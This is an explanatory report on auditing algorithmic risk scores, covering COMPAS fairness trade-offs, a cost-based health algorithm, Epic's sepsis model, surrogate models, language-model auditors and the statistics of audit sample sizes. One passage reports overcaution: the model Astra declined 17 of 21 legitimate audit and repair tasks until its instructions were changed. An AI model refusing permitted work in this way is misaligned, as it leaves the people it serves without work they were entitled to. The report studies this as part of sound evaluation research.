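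Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must non-reoffenders. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal, and it can come close only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the algorithm with a judge would not remove the conflict. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) also describes conflicts between fairness conditions.

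The proofs don't show which standard an auditor should use. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason for doubt is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose police start arresting more people from group A for trivial offences, which adds 750 people with low scores, 20% of whom reoffend. Group A's false positive rate falls from 33% to 17%, although nobody already in the group gets a different score.

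Calibration isn't enough either. A court could ignore everything about defendants except their group, and score everyone in group A at 40% and everyone in group B at 28%. If those are the groups' actual rates, the scores are perfectly calibrated. But with a cut-off at 30%, the court would detain all of group A and release all of group B.

An auditor should therefore report both measures, along with the base rates, but the two measures are evidence of different things. If a score is badly calibrated for one group, officials who treat equal scores equally will misjudge that group's risk. ProPublica found one such problem that got less attention than its findings on race: 47.5% of women with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

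A gap in false positive rates, by contrast, describes who is affected by the mistakes. Chouldechova showed that if a high score adds a fixed penalty, the gap in average penalties between two groups' non-reoffenders is that penalty times the gap in their false positive rates. If a high score adds ten months in jail, group A's non-reoffenders serve 2.2 months more on average than group B's. If it instead brings a place on a support programme, group A's non-reoffenders get more help on average. The error rates don't prove that COMPAS treated equally risky defendants differently, but they are a good reason to be careful about attaching harsh penalties to its scores.

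### A score that predicted the wrong thing

Calibration also depends on choosing the right outcome. Hospitals used the American health algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care, but it predicted cost instead of medical need. It was well calibrated for cost, and it did not use race as an input.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital to their later medical costs and health. The costs showed little sign of bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and blood tests also showed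 that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

This happened because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how much care they needed. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the reasons for the lower spending include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

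Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the effect on who got help. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital would not get the same result by retraining the algorithm, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year after the score, which isn't available when the score is calculated.

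A separate experiment gives a better idea of what retraining could do. The researchers trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. Predicting active chronic conditions instead of total cost raised the share of Black patients in the top 3% of scores from 14.1% to 26.7%.

The manufacturer confirmed the problem on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried predicting a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

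Cost was an understandable choice, since the programme partly aimed to save money and insurers already had the data. An auditor with only the scores and the bills would probably have approved the algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues also had medical records, which let them find the problem, and they could explain it because they knew what the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict.

### The Epic sepsis score

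Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill within days, so hospitals want to catch it early. In 2018, Epic, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, in 2,552 of which the patient developed sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), but only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). The alerts identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time.

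The sepsis model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.83, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. ProPublica used a similar measure for COMPAS's risk categories and got a result close to 0.63.

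Part of the discrepancy came from how each side defined sepsis. The Michigan researchers used diagnostic criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare, while Epic's definition relied on billing codes. One of the researchers accepted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but called its definition "imprecise". A hospital deciding whether to buy the model has good reason to prefer the researchers' definition, because it wants to find sick patients early rather than predict its own billing.

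The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that the model did no better than a coin toss when it used data from before patients received treatment or tests. An auditor of any early-warning score therefore has to check when the score rose, as well as whether it was right.

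Other hospitals got different results, so an audit at one hospital is weak evidence of how the model performs at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

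Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version did better at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It still raised many false alarms. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. To catch sepsis within the next 12 hours, hospitals would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each real case.

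The comparison might make the new version look better than it is. Doctors saw its alerts but not the old version's, and an alert could prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that counted as evidence of infection. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates didn't change after the switch, so a large effect on the comparison is unlikely.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from doctors. Across 198,494 encounters at another health system, they got an AUC of 0.89 with a sepsis definition like Wong and colleagues'. The AUC didn't fall when they used only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactic acid test, which can also be a sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.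 The new version therefore seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did, though it may not be entirely independent of them.

Dutta and colleagues also judged the same scores by two other common definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. The scores run from 0 to 100 but aren't probabilities, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. At any alert threshold, no more than half of the flagged patients developed sepsis. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. In Wong and colleagues' study, catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

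By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### When the outcome data are biased

An audit can compare scores only with recorded outcomes. ProPublica's audit and Northpointe's defence both counted arrests, but many people commit crimes without being caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the "false positives" in Broward County may have reoffended without being arrested.

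This matters most if police catch reoffenders from one group more often. The base rates of 40% and 28% in the worked example could come from groups that reoffend at the same rate. If half of each group reoffends, and police arrest 80% of group A's reoffenders but only 56% of group B's, then 40% of group A and 28% of group B get arrested. The score would still pass a calibration test, because the test uses the same arrests, but it would overstate group A's risk of reoffending relative to group B's.

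More data of the same kind won't solve this. An auditor can look for outcomes that depend less on police discretion, or survey people about crimes that never led to an arrest. The auditor can also calculate, as in the example, how different the arrest rates would have to be to explain the gap, and then judge whether that difference is plausible. Obermeyer and colleagues list similar problems elsewhere. For example, a hiring algorithm that predicts supervisors' ratings can learn the supervisors' prejudices, and an auditor who checks it against those ratings won't notice the bias.

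### When the outcome data are missing

Some outcomes are never recorded. Wong and colleagues counted sepsis only in patients who had cultures taken and received antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated was counted as not having sepsis. If the model also failed to flag that patient, the audit counts its prediction as correct.

Decisions based on a score can also prevent the outcome it predicts. A defendant in jail has less opportunity to be arrested again, so if judges detain people with high scores, some of those people will look like false positives. In one of its analyses, ProPublica accounted for this by leaving people out of the comparison while they were locked up.

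Lending has the most obvious gap, because rejected applicants never get the chance to repay. With its cut-off at 30%, the toy lender has outcome data for applicants from district A with one missed payment, but none for their counterparts in district B, whose score is 35.4%. Suppose only 23% of those district B applicants would default, the same as in district A. The extra 0.6 for the district would then be wrong, and the lender would be turning away good customers because of where they live. Its records would never show this, because they contain no outcomes for the people it rejected. The scores could be perfectly calibrated across the loans it made, and the auditor still couldn't calculate a false positive rate.

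The auditor could look at whether the rejected applicants got loans elsewhere and repaid them. But other lenders may have approved only the safest of them, or charged higher interest that made default more likely. A more reliable method is for the lender to approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. Of 300 such borrowers from district B with one missed payment, about 106 should default if the lender's score is right, and about 69 if the district makes no difference. The experiment costs money, and some of the borrowers would end up with debts they couldn't repay. An outside auditor can't run it without the lender's agreement.

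## Reconstructing what the model computes from its answers

Paired queries and group comparisons test suspicions an auditor already has. An auditor who never wonders about the toy lender's districts won't switch them. The auditor can instead work out the lender's whole formula from its answers, then look through it for anything odd. The result is a surrogate model, a simpler model that the auditor fits to the audited model's answers to describe it.

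The toy scorer is easy to reconstruct if the lender returns log-odds. An applicant from district A with a clean record gets −2.0, which is the constant. One missed payment raises this to −1.2, so a missed payment adds 0.8. Changing the first applicant's district to B gives −1.4, so district B adds 0.6. The auditor can then predict 0.2 for an applicant in district B with two missed payments, and a fourth query confirms it.

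Three queries are enough only because the auditor guessed correctly that the formula adds up its inputs. Real scorers can have dozens of inputs, some of which level off or matter only in combination. The usual procedure is therefore more general:

1. Collect many cases and record the audited model's score for each.
2. Choose a readable form for the surrogate, such as a weighted sum or a small decision tree.
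3. Find the weights that bring the surrogate's scores closest to the real ones, usually by minimising the squared differences.
4. Compare the two sets of scores on fresh cases.

The standard measure of how faithful a surrogate is to the audited model is

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*g*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)² ÷ Σ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)²

where *f*ᵢ is the audited model's score for case *i*, *g*ᵢ is the surrogate's, and *f̄* is the average of the audited model's scores. An *R*² of 1 means that the surrogate matches every score. An *R*² of 0 means that it does no better than giving everybody the average.

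Suppose the toy lender returns probabilities and the auditor fits a weighted sum to them without converting them to log-odds. For the six kinds of applicant with up to two missed payments, the best fit is

probability = 9.2% + 15.9 points × (missed payments) + 11.7 points × (if the applicant lives in district B)

The surrogate has an *R*² of 0.98, which most people would consider excellent, but it adds 11.7 points for district B regardless of the applicant's record. The real figure for applicants with a clean record is 7.9, so an auditor who trusted the surrogate would overstate the district's effect on them by almost half.

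### Where the surrogate fits badly

*R*² depends on which cases the auditor uses. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, points out that a surrogate's overall error is a weighted average:

overall error = Σ (share of cases in region *k*) × (average error in region *k*)

A poor fit in a region with few cases hardly affects the overall measure of fit. Burger trained a neural network on an artificial problem with two inputs, picked 50 points where its predicted probability was close to 50%, and fitted a separate surrogate to the area around each point. On a scale like that of *R*², the surrogates averaged 0.742 over the whole area but only 0.258 close to the point they were meant to explain. The artificial problem has a sharply curved boundary, so the contrast may be smaller for an ordinary credit score. Still, borderline cases are where a small error in the surrogate can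 change the predicted decision.

The invented cases may also be impossible. Burger added random noise to records from an American census dataset and found that about 73% of the resulting people had physically impossible values, such as negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between the inputs didn't help. A surrogate fitted to those cases would mostly describe how the model treats impossible cases.

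An auditor can usually improve the fit by adding terms, but the surrogate then gets harder to read. With 25 inputs, there are already 300 possible pairs that could interact. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the compromise as minimising a combination of two quantities, which amounts to

(lack of faithfulness) + λ × (complexity)

where λ is how much faithfulness the auditor will give up for a simpler surrogate. No formula can supply the right λ, because it depends on whether a person or a program will read the result. If only a complex surrogate fits, the paper recommends adding readable summaries such as partial-dependence curves.

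### Comparing a model of the scores with a model of the outcomes

Surrogates can also be useful to an auditor who has only records. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, fitted two models to the same past cases. The first, the mimic model, predicted the score each person received. The second, the outcome model, predicted what later happened to them. Both were sums of curves, normally one per input, so the researchers could subtract one model's curve from the other's:

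difference for an input = its contribution to the mimic model − its contribution to the outcome model

A positive difference means that the score attaches more risk to that input than the outcomes support. The toy lender's mimic model gives district B 0.6. If living there had no effect on default, the outcome model would give it about zero, and the difference of about 0.6 would reveal the mistake.

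The subtraction only makes sense if both models use the same scale. The Chicago Police Department's score for the risk of being involved in a shooting was nearly unrelated to actual risk at values below 350, and above that it rose steeply with risk. Tan and colleagues therefore first transformed the score so that it rose linearly with the log-odds of the outcome.

Researchers tested the method on scores when they already knew something about how those scores were calculated. One score, which predicted whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon, added 3, 1 and 1 points for three circumstances. The mimic model recovered those weights and gave everything else a weight of zero. The Chicago data had 16 characteristics, and the police said they used eight of them. The mimic model's curves were flat for the other eight, which included race and sex.

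Tan and colleagues then applied the method to scores they knew less about. For loans from Lending Club, an online lender, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than afterwards. The company's score reflected this only weakly, perhaps because it was slow to update the score. For COMPAS, the number of previous offences had a similar effect in the mimic and outcome models. But COMPAS seemed to assign more risk to Black defendants and to women than the outcomes supported, and less to white defendants.

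The COMPAS result is much weaker than the Chicago one because the mimic model was poor. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and more flexible models did no better. Tan and colleagues tested one likely reason, that the data lacked an input the score used. If such an input also predicts the outcome, the mimic and outcome models will tend to make errors on the same people. The two models' errors were positively correlated for COMPAS, at 0.10 to 0.13, but not detectably for Lending Club or the weapon score, so ProPublica's COMPAS data probably did lack something important.

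That makes any conclusion about race risky. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, note that COMPAS draws on 137 variables from a questionnaire, many of which ProPublica did not have. If a missing answer is correlated with age or race, a reconstruction can attribute the answer's effect to age or race. They raise this objection to ProPublica's regression and to a reconstruction using a generalised additive model, the same family as Tan and colleagues' models.

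The result also depends on the shape assumed for each variable's effect. ProPublica's regression treated the effect of age as a straight line, as did COMPAS's documentation. Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history. If the documentation were right, these scores would form a straight line. Instead, they fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50. Once Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve, they no longer found clear evidence that COMPAS depended on race. Their analysis rests on assumptions that only COMPAS's maker can check, so it doesn't establish that COMPAS is independent of race.

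### A blinded test on stroke models

An auditor with query access sets every input, so none are missing. The remaining difficulty is deciding which of thousands of possible patterns to look for. A language model can do this search, and Liu and Yang's stroke audit tested how well it does so.

Their data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries between 1991 and 1996. They trained models on the 11,749 patients who joined earliest, using 25 facts recorded when each patient entered the trial. The four kinds of model were a logistic regression, a neural network, gradient-boosted trees, and an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a stepped curve for each input and for some pairs. They trained one model of each kind to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months. The eight clean models were about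 equally accurate, with AUCs of around 0.79. They also made three flawed copies of each, bringing the total to 32.

If *f*(*x*) is a clean model's log-odds for patient *x*, the flawed copy returns

*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + δ(*x*)

where δ is the planted flaw.

| Flaw | δ(*x*) | Example | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-scored subgroup | −1.0 for patients who meet every condition | Women who have lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 |
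| Reversed risk factor | −2 × [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ref)] | Drowsiness lowers the risk | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | +1.0 or −1.0 above a cut-off | Risk jumps when systolic blood pressure passes 159 | 24 of 24 |

In the second formula, *x*ref is the same patient with the risk factor set to a reference value, such as "not drowsy". Suppose a patient's log-odds are −1.0 when alert and 0.1 when drowsy, so drowsiness adds 1.1. The flaw subtracts twice that, which leaves the drowsy patient at −2.1. Subtracting it once would only cancel the effect. With the flaw, drowsiness lowers this patient's predicted risk from 27% to 11% instead of raising it to 52%.

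The auditor was GPT-6 Astra. It could write code that used a calculator to get the audited model's log-odds for any patients it invented, but it had no access to patient records, the internet or the model's internals. It did not know which models had flaws. For each model, it had to write a surrogate and list problems and any medically unexpected relationships. It audited every black-box model three times. An audit took a median of 16 minutes and 12 uses of the calculator, each of which could score many patients.

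Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first run and had a program apply them. For example, a planted subgroup counted as found only if the patients it shared with the reported subgroup made up at least half of all patients in the two subgroups combined. They also kept a record of all 1,219 uses of the calculator in the black-box runs, and none was an attempt to look inside the audited model.

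Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three misses were on the same model, where the flaw reversed the effect of a disorder of spatial vision. This was the smallest reversal in the study, since the disorder added only 0.29 to the log-odds in the clean model.

The three runs on each model always agreed, so the repeats added no information about how Astra would do on other models. Liu and Yang accounted for this by calculating the effective number of runs as *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ], where *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the number per model and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same model. With ρ equal to 1, the 72 runs count as 24, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%.

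Astra's surrogates were also faithful, with an average *R*² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a 42-term surrogate of the kind an analyst might fit. Astra's typical surrogate had 128 terms and the longest had 347, so some of the advantage probably came from length. Liu and Yang accept that no clinician could read such a formula at a glance. A program can use it to predict the model's output, but a hospital that wants to understand its stroke score would need a much shorter formula, which would be less faithful.

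### The script that found everything

Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program that used queries to look for the flaws. It found all 24, and none of its 45 reports failed the check on reported problems. Given these results, a hospital might reasonably question whether it should pay for a language model.

The comparison favours the script in several ways. Liu and Yang knew which three kinds of flaw they had planted and wrote a search for each. They gave the script a list of risk factors whose direction of effect doctors already know, whereas Astra had to rely on its own medical knowledge. The script also measured problems in the same way as the check, with thresholds at least as strict, so its reports were almost certain to pass. Even so, an early version found no planted subgroups in a trial on simulated outcomes, and Liu and Yang improved it before the main test.

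Astra also had help from its prompt, which never mentioned planted flaws but asked for problems of exactly the three kinds that Liu and Yang had planted. An auditor who knows to look for steps can vary each input gradually and watch for jumps in the output. A real model might have a flaw of some other kind, such as treating a missing blood pressure reading as zero. The experiment doesn't show whether Astra would find a flaw that nobody had described to it. A language model would be most useful for finding such flaws, because nobody can write a script to detect a flaw they haven't thought of.

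### Long lists of problems

Astra reported 1,132 problems in the black-box runs, although there were only 24 planted flaws. A program could check 1,089 of the reports against the audited model. For a report of a step or a subgroup to pass, the effect had to average at least 0.25 in log-odds. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% did.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
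|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: real on average, but below 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true of at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Only the reports in the last row look like ordinary false alarms, and some of those may be true for a narrow patient profile that Astra constructed. Nearly all the reports in the second row described small steps in the two kinds of model whose predictions move in steps by design. The median step was 0.15, which would turn a 50% risk into about 54%. However, Liu and Yang devised the categories of failure after seeing the results and set no minimum size for a "real" effect. One in eight of the small steps was under 0.05, a size that hardly anybody would want corrected.

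Astra listed 17.3 problems per run for clean models and 10.0 for flawed ones. When it found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed that flaw first, which would help a reader in a hurry. But a reader doesn't know beforehand whether a model has a serious flaw, and Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. In 11 of those 21 runs, the researchers could not find the first problem listed in the model.

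False alarms are a problem for other automated audits too. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request needs a physicist's attention. The model had no tools and had to work out what each network did from the weights alone. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, but cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pressed for an answer. It tentatively cleared a third, raised a false alarm about a fourth, and never reached a verdict on the fifth.

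An auditor can show that a model has a flaw with one good example, but can show that the model is safe only by ruling out every flaw that matters. This is a serious limitation for hospitals and regulators, which mostly want to know whether a model is safe to use.

### With and without the weights

Liu and Yang let Astra audit the two clean neural networks again with their weights loaded in the calculator. The average *R*² of its surrogates was 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone. Two networks are very little evidence, but a larger experiment on simulated patients had given a similar result.

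For that experiment in *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) invented patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks with up to 38,401 weights to predict death within a month. Some networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high. With a calculator, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, 12 of which allowed only queries. In 21 runs on networks with no planted relationship, it never falsely reported one of the planted kinds.

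Having a calculator mattered more than having the weights. Without a calculator, Astra could read networks of 353 weights, but with 3,457 weights it found the relationship between two laboratory values in only one of three runs. It wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned, and used a rough approximation instead. Astra was worst at repairing networks, which does require changing their weights.

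The same study included a more realistic flaw. Liu and Yang lowered the recorded death rate of women farmers over 65, as if families had taken dying patients home and nobody had recorded the deaths. The trained network then scored these women 1.6 lower in log-odds than an otherwise identical network trained on correct records. Astra found the group in all six runs in which it had a calculator, including three without the weights. Two less capable models put the age limit at 70 instead of 65, and a third missed the group.

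Instructions also made a large difference. Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks when it had no calculator and was told only to answer the user's request. One reason it gave was that nobody can say a group's risk is "too low" without a reference for what it should be. That is correct, and the report on the women farmers depended on choosing such a reference. The refusals stopped after Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling Astra to choose the most defensible option, state it and carry on. Anyone who uses a language model as an auditor should therefore publish its instructions along with its findings.

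### True of the model, false of the patients

A surrogate can match a model's predictions closely and still predict the actual outcomes much less accurately than the model does. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a weighted sum to its predictions. This surrogate had an *R*² of 0.92 against the network's predictions, but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network had an *R*² of 0.87 against the actual costs, and a weighted sum fitted directly to those costs had 0.78.

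Liu and Yang's stroke audit measured how often this happens with individual claims. From the eight clean models, Astra listed 601 relationships that were not on the list of established risk factors. The researchers tested each on patients who joined the trial later, adjusting for the other inputs. Only 68, or 11%, held. Relationships generated by pairing inputs at random and choosing a random direction held 6% of the time.

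A simple statistical scan of the earlier patients did better, with 28% of its 101 candidates holding, but these were only the strongest it found. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers discarded every candidate that failed the same test on the earlier patients. Of those remaining, 33% of Astra's and 30% of the scan's held, a difference well within chance. The filter also removed half of the 68 relationships from Astra that held later.

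Astra may have described the models accurately despite these failures, because a flexible model learns accidents of its training data along with real patterns, and an accurate description includes both. In the simulated experiment, three networks trained on different samples from the same group of patients even shared relationships that Liu and Yang had not put into the simulation. An auditor who finds the same surprising pattern in several models trained on the same data therefore can't conclude that it is real.

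Both kinds of claim matter to patients, but they call for different responses. If a hospital's model lowers its risk estimate for women farmers over 65, the hospital needs to know, whether or not their risk is actually lower. To tell whether the estimate is too low, the hospital needs data on how many of these women die.

### Proposing and checking

Liu and Yang suggest that a language model should propose problems and a program should check each one with more queries to the audited model before anybody reads the list. To check for a step, the program can compare scores just below and just above the cut-off. For a reversed risk factor, it can run paired queries on many patients. For a subgroup, it can fit a sum of separate effects to the scores and test whether the group's scores still differ from what the fit predicts.

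The check needs a scale and a threshold. Suppose a language model reports that the toy lender penalises a second missed payment more heavily in district B than in district A. This is true in probabilities, where the second missed payment adds 19.5 percentage points in B and 17.0 in A, but false in log-odds, where it adds 0.8 in both. The threshold should depend on what the score is for. A step of 0.15 may be trivial in a score that a doctor glances at, but it could matter a lot if the hospital automatically refuses treatment to patients just above it.

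Nusrat and Nusrat's language model also proposed repairs to the networks. When it wrongly reported a fault in a healthy network, applying its repair without a check turned 2,018 correct decisions into wrong ones. Across all their audits, including those by other language models, the researchers tested 49 claims on fresh requests. They confirmed 37, judged eight partly right and rejected four. All four false claims were about the same rule, the only one in the protocol with two conditions. That suggests the language models sometimes guessed where a mistake was likely.

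Software developers have the same problem with automated bug reports. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes high rates of false alarms from language models that look for bugs, and proposes backing each report with a program that triggers the bug. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), an agent wrote and ran tests, and a language model discarded false positives before the researchers reported anything. Developers had rejected only 3 of the 180 reports, though they had not yet answered some of the others.

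Checking the language model's reports removes false alarms but doesn't reveal flaws it failed to report. Nusrat and Nusrat trained three networks to wrongly send requests to automatic planning instead of to a physicist when the request named a missing structure and the treatment volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, out of a possible range of 80 to 400. The language model could query each network up to 150 times but had no access to the weights, and it found the flaw in only one of the three.

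## How many queries an audit needs

The flaw that Nusrat and Nusrat's language model missed in two of three networks affected 1.25% of the possible range of treatment volumes. An auditor who already knows to name a missing structure, and picks volumes at random, needs about 240 queries for a 95% chance of hitting the flaw. Going through the range in steps of 4 cubic centimetres takes only 80. The number also depends on what the auditor wants to know. A single query can expose a rare flaw, but measuring a gap between two groups takes many, because one person's result is weak evidence about their group.

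### Sampling error

Suppose a lender declines 30% of a sample of 200 applicants from one group and 20% of a sample of 200 from another. The measured gap is 10 percentage points, but a different 400 applicants would probably give a different figure. This is sampling error, and auditors usually express it as a 95% margin:

margin = 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people. If the auditor drew many such samples, the measured gap would be within the margin of the true one about 95% of the time. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.21/200 + 0.16/200), or 8.4 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 18.4 points.

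The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many. A margin of 2 points takes about 3,550 people per group. The margin depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 380 people from the first group and 20 from the second, the total is still 400, but the margin is 18.1 points.

Pairing reduces the number of queries an audit needs. Suppose the auditor submits 200 applicants twice, changing one input, and 20 of them lose their approval while nobody gains one. The difference is again 10 points after 400 queries, but the margin of error is only 4.2 points because each applicant is otherwise identical in both queries. However, this measures the effect of one input, not the gap between two groups of real people.

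Auditors often want to check many subgroups, which leaves fewer people in each and makes false alarms more likely. If 20 subgroups have no gap and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.02, and the auditor needs about 2.4 times as many people per subgroup for the same margin. Cen and Alur warn that auditors may not know beforehand how many tests they will run, since one result can prompt another test. They also warn that reusing the same data for several audits invalidates the usual guarantees.

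### From a legal standard to a test

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor writes the legal or ethical standard as a quantity that must not be above zero, such as

*g* = |group 1's approval rate − group 2's approval rate| − tolerance

and then picks a null hypothesis, which is the claim that stands unless there is strong enough evidence against it. If the null hypothesis is that the lender complies, the auditor bears the burden of proof. If it is that the lender does not comply, the lender bears it. Somebody must also decide how great a risk of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis is acceptable, often 5%.

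The choice of null hypothesis can determine whether a lender passes an audit. Suppose the law allows a gap of up to 5 points. In the audit with 200 people per group, the plausible range was 1.6 to 18.4 points, so neither the auditor nor the lender can prove whether the gap exceeds the limit. The lender passes if the law presumes compliance and fails if it presumes a violation. With 3,550 people per group, the range would be 8 to 12 points, and the lender would fail under either presumption.

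The presumption also affects what companies disclose. Cen and Alur argue that if the law presumes compliance, employers covered by New York's Local Law 144 have an incentive to release as little data as possible. The opposite presumption would reward them for releasing more, but small employers could fail simply because few people apply. Even if an employer rejected exactly 25% of each group, it would need about 580 applicants per group to show that the gap in rejection rates was under 5 percentage points. Presuming non-compliance is therefore more reasonable for a company that scores thousands of people.

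The New York law also calls for "statistically significant" audits without specifying a null hypothesis. A test can produce significant evidence against a null hypothesis but never in favour of it. If the auditor takes compliance as the null hypothesis and the hiring tool is fair, collecting more data won't lead to a significant result, except by chance.

An audit can find no significant difference between two groups even when a real difference exists. Suppose a lender declines 25% of one group and 20% of another. An audit with 200 people per group would detect this gap only about 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the auditor would need about 1,090 people per group. Auditors who find no significant gap should always publish the margin of error, so that readers can tell how large a gap the audit could have missed.

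### Stopping once the evidence is strong enough

An auditor who plans for thousands of queries will waste most of them if the gap is very large. A sequential audit avoids this by checking the evidence as it comes in and stopping when there is enough.

The obvious way to do this is to run an ordinary test after every batch of queries and stop at the first significant result. This breaks the test, because each check gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers who know the dangers of running many tests often overlook this one. The problem is familiar from clinical trials. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* gives the total risk of a false alarm when a treatment has no effect and researchers use a 5% threshold at every check:

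| Number of checks | Risk of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

An auditor who kept repeating a test forever without correcting for the repetition would eventually get a false alarm. In the experiments in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023), the false alarm rate of uncorrected repeated testing sometimes exceeded 50%.

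Chugg and colleagues propose a test based on an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets that the system treats two groups differently. In a simplified version with a lender's system, she sees one decision from each group each round. She bets a quarter of her money that the lender will decline the person from group 1 and approve the person from group 2. If she is right, she gains 25%. If the opposite happens, she loses 25%, and if both people get the same decision, her money doesn't change.

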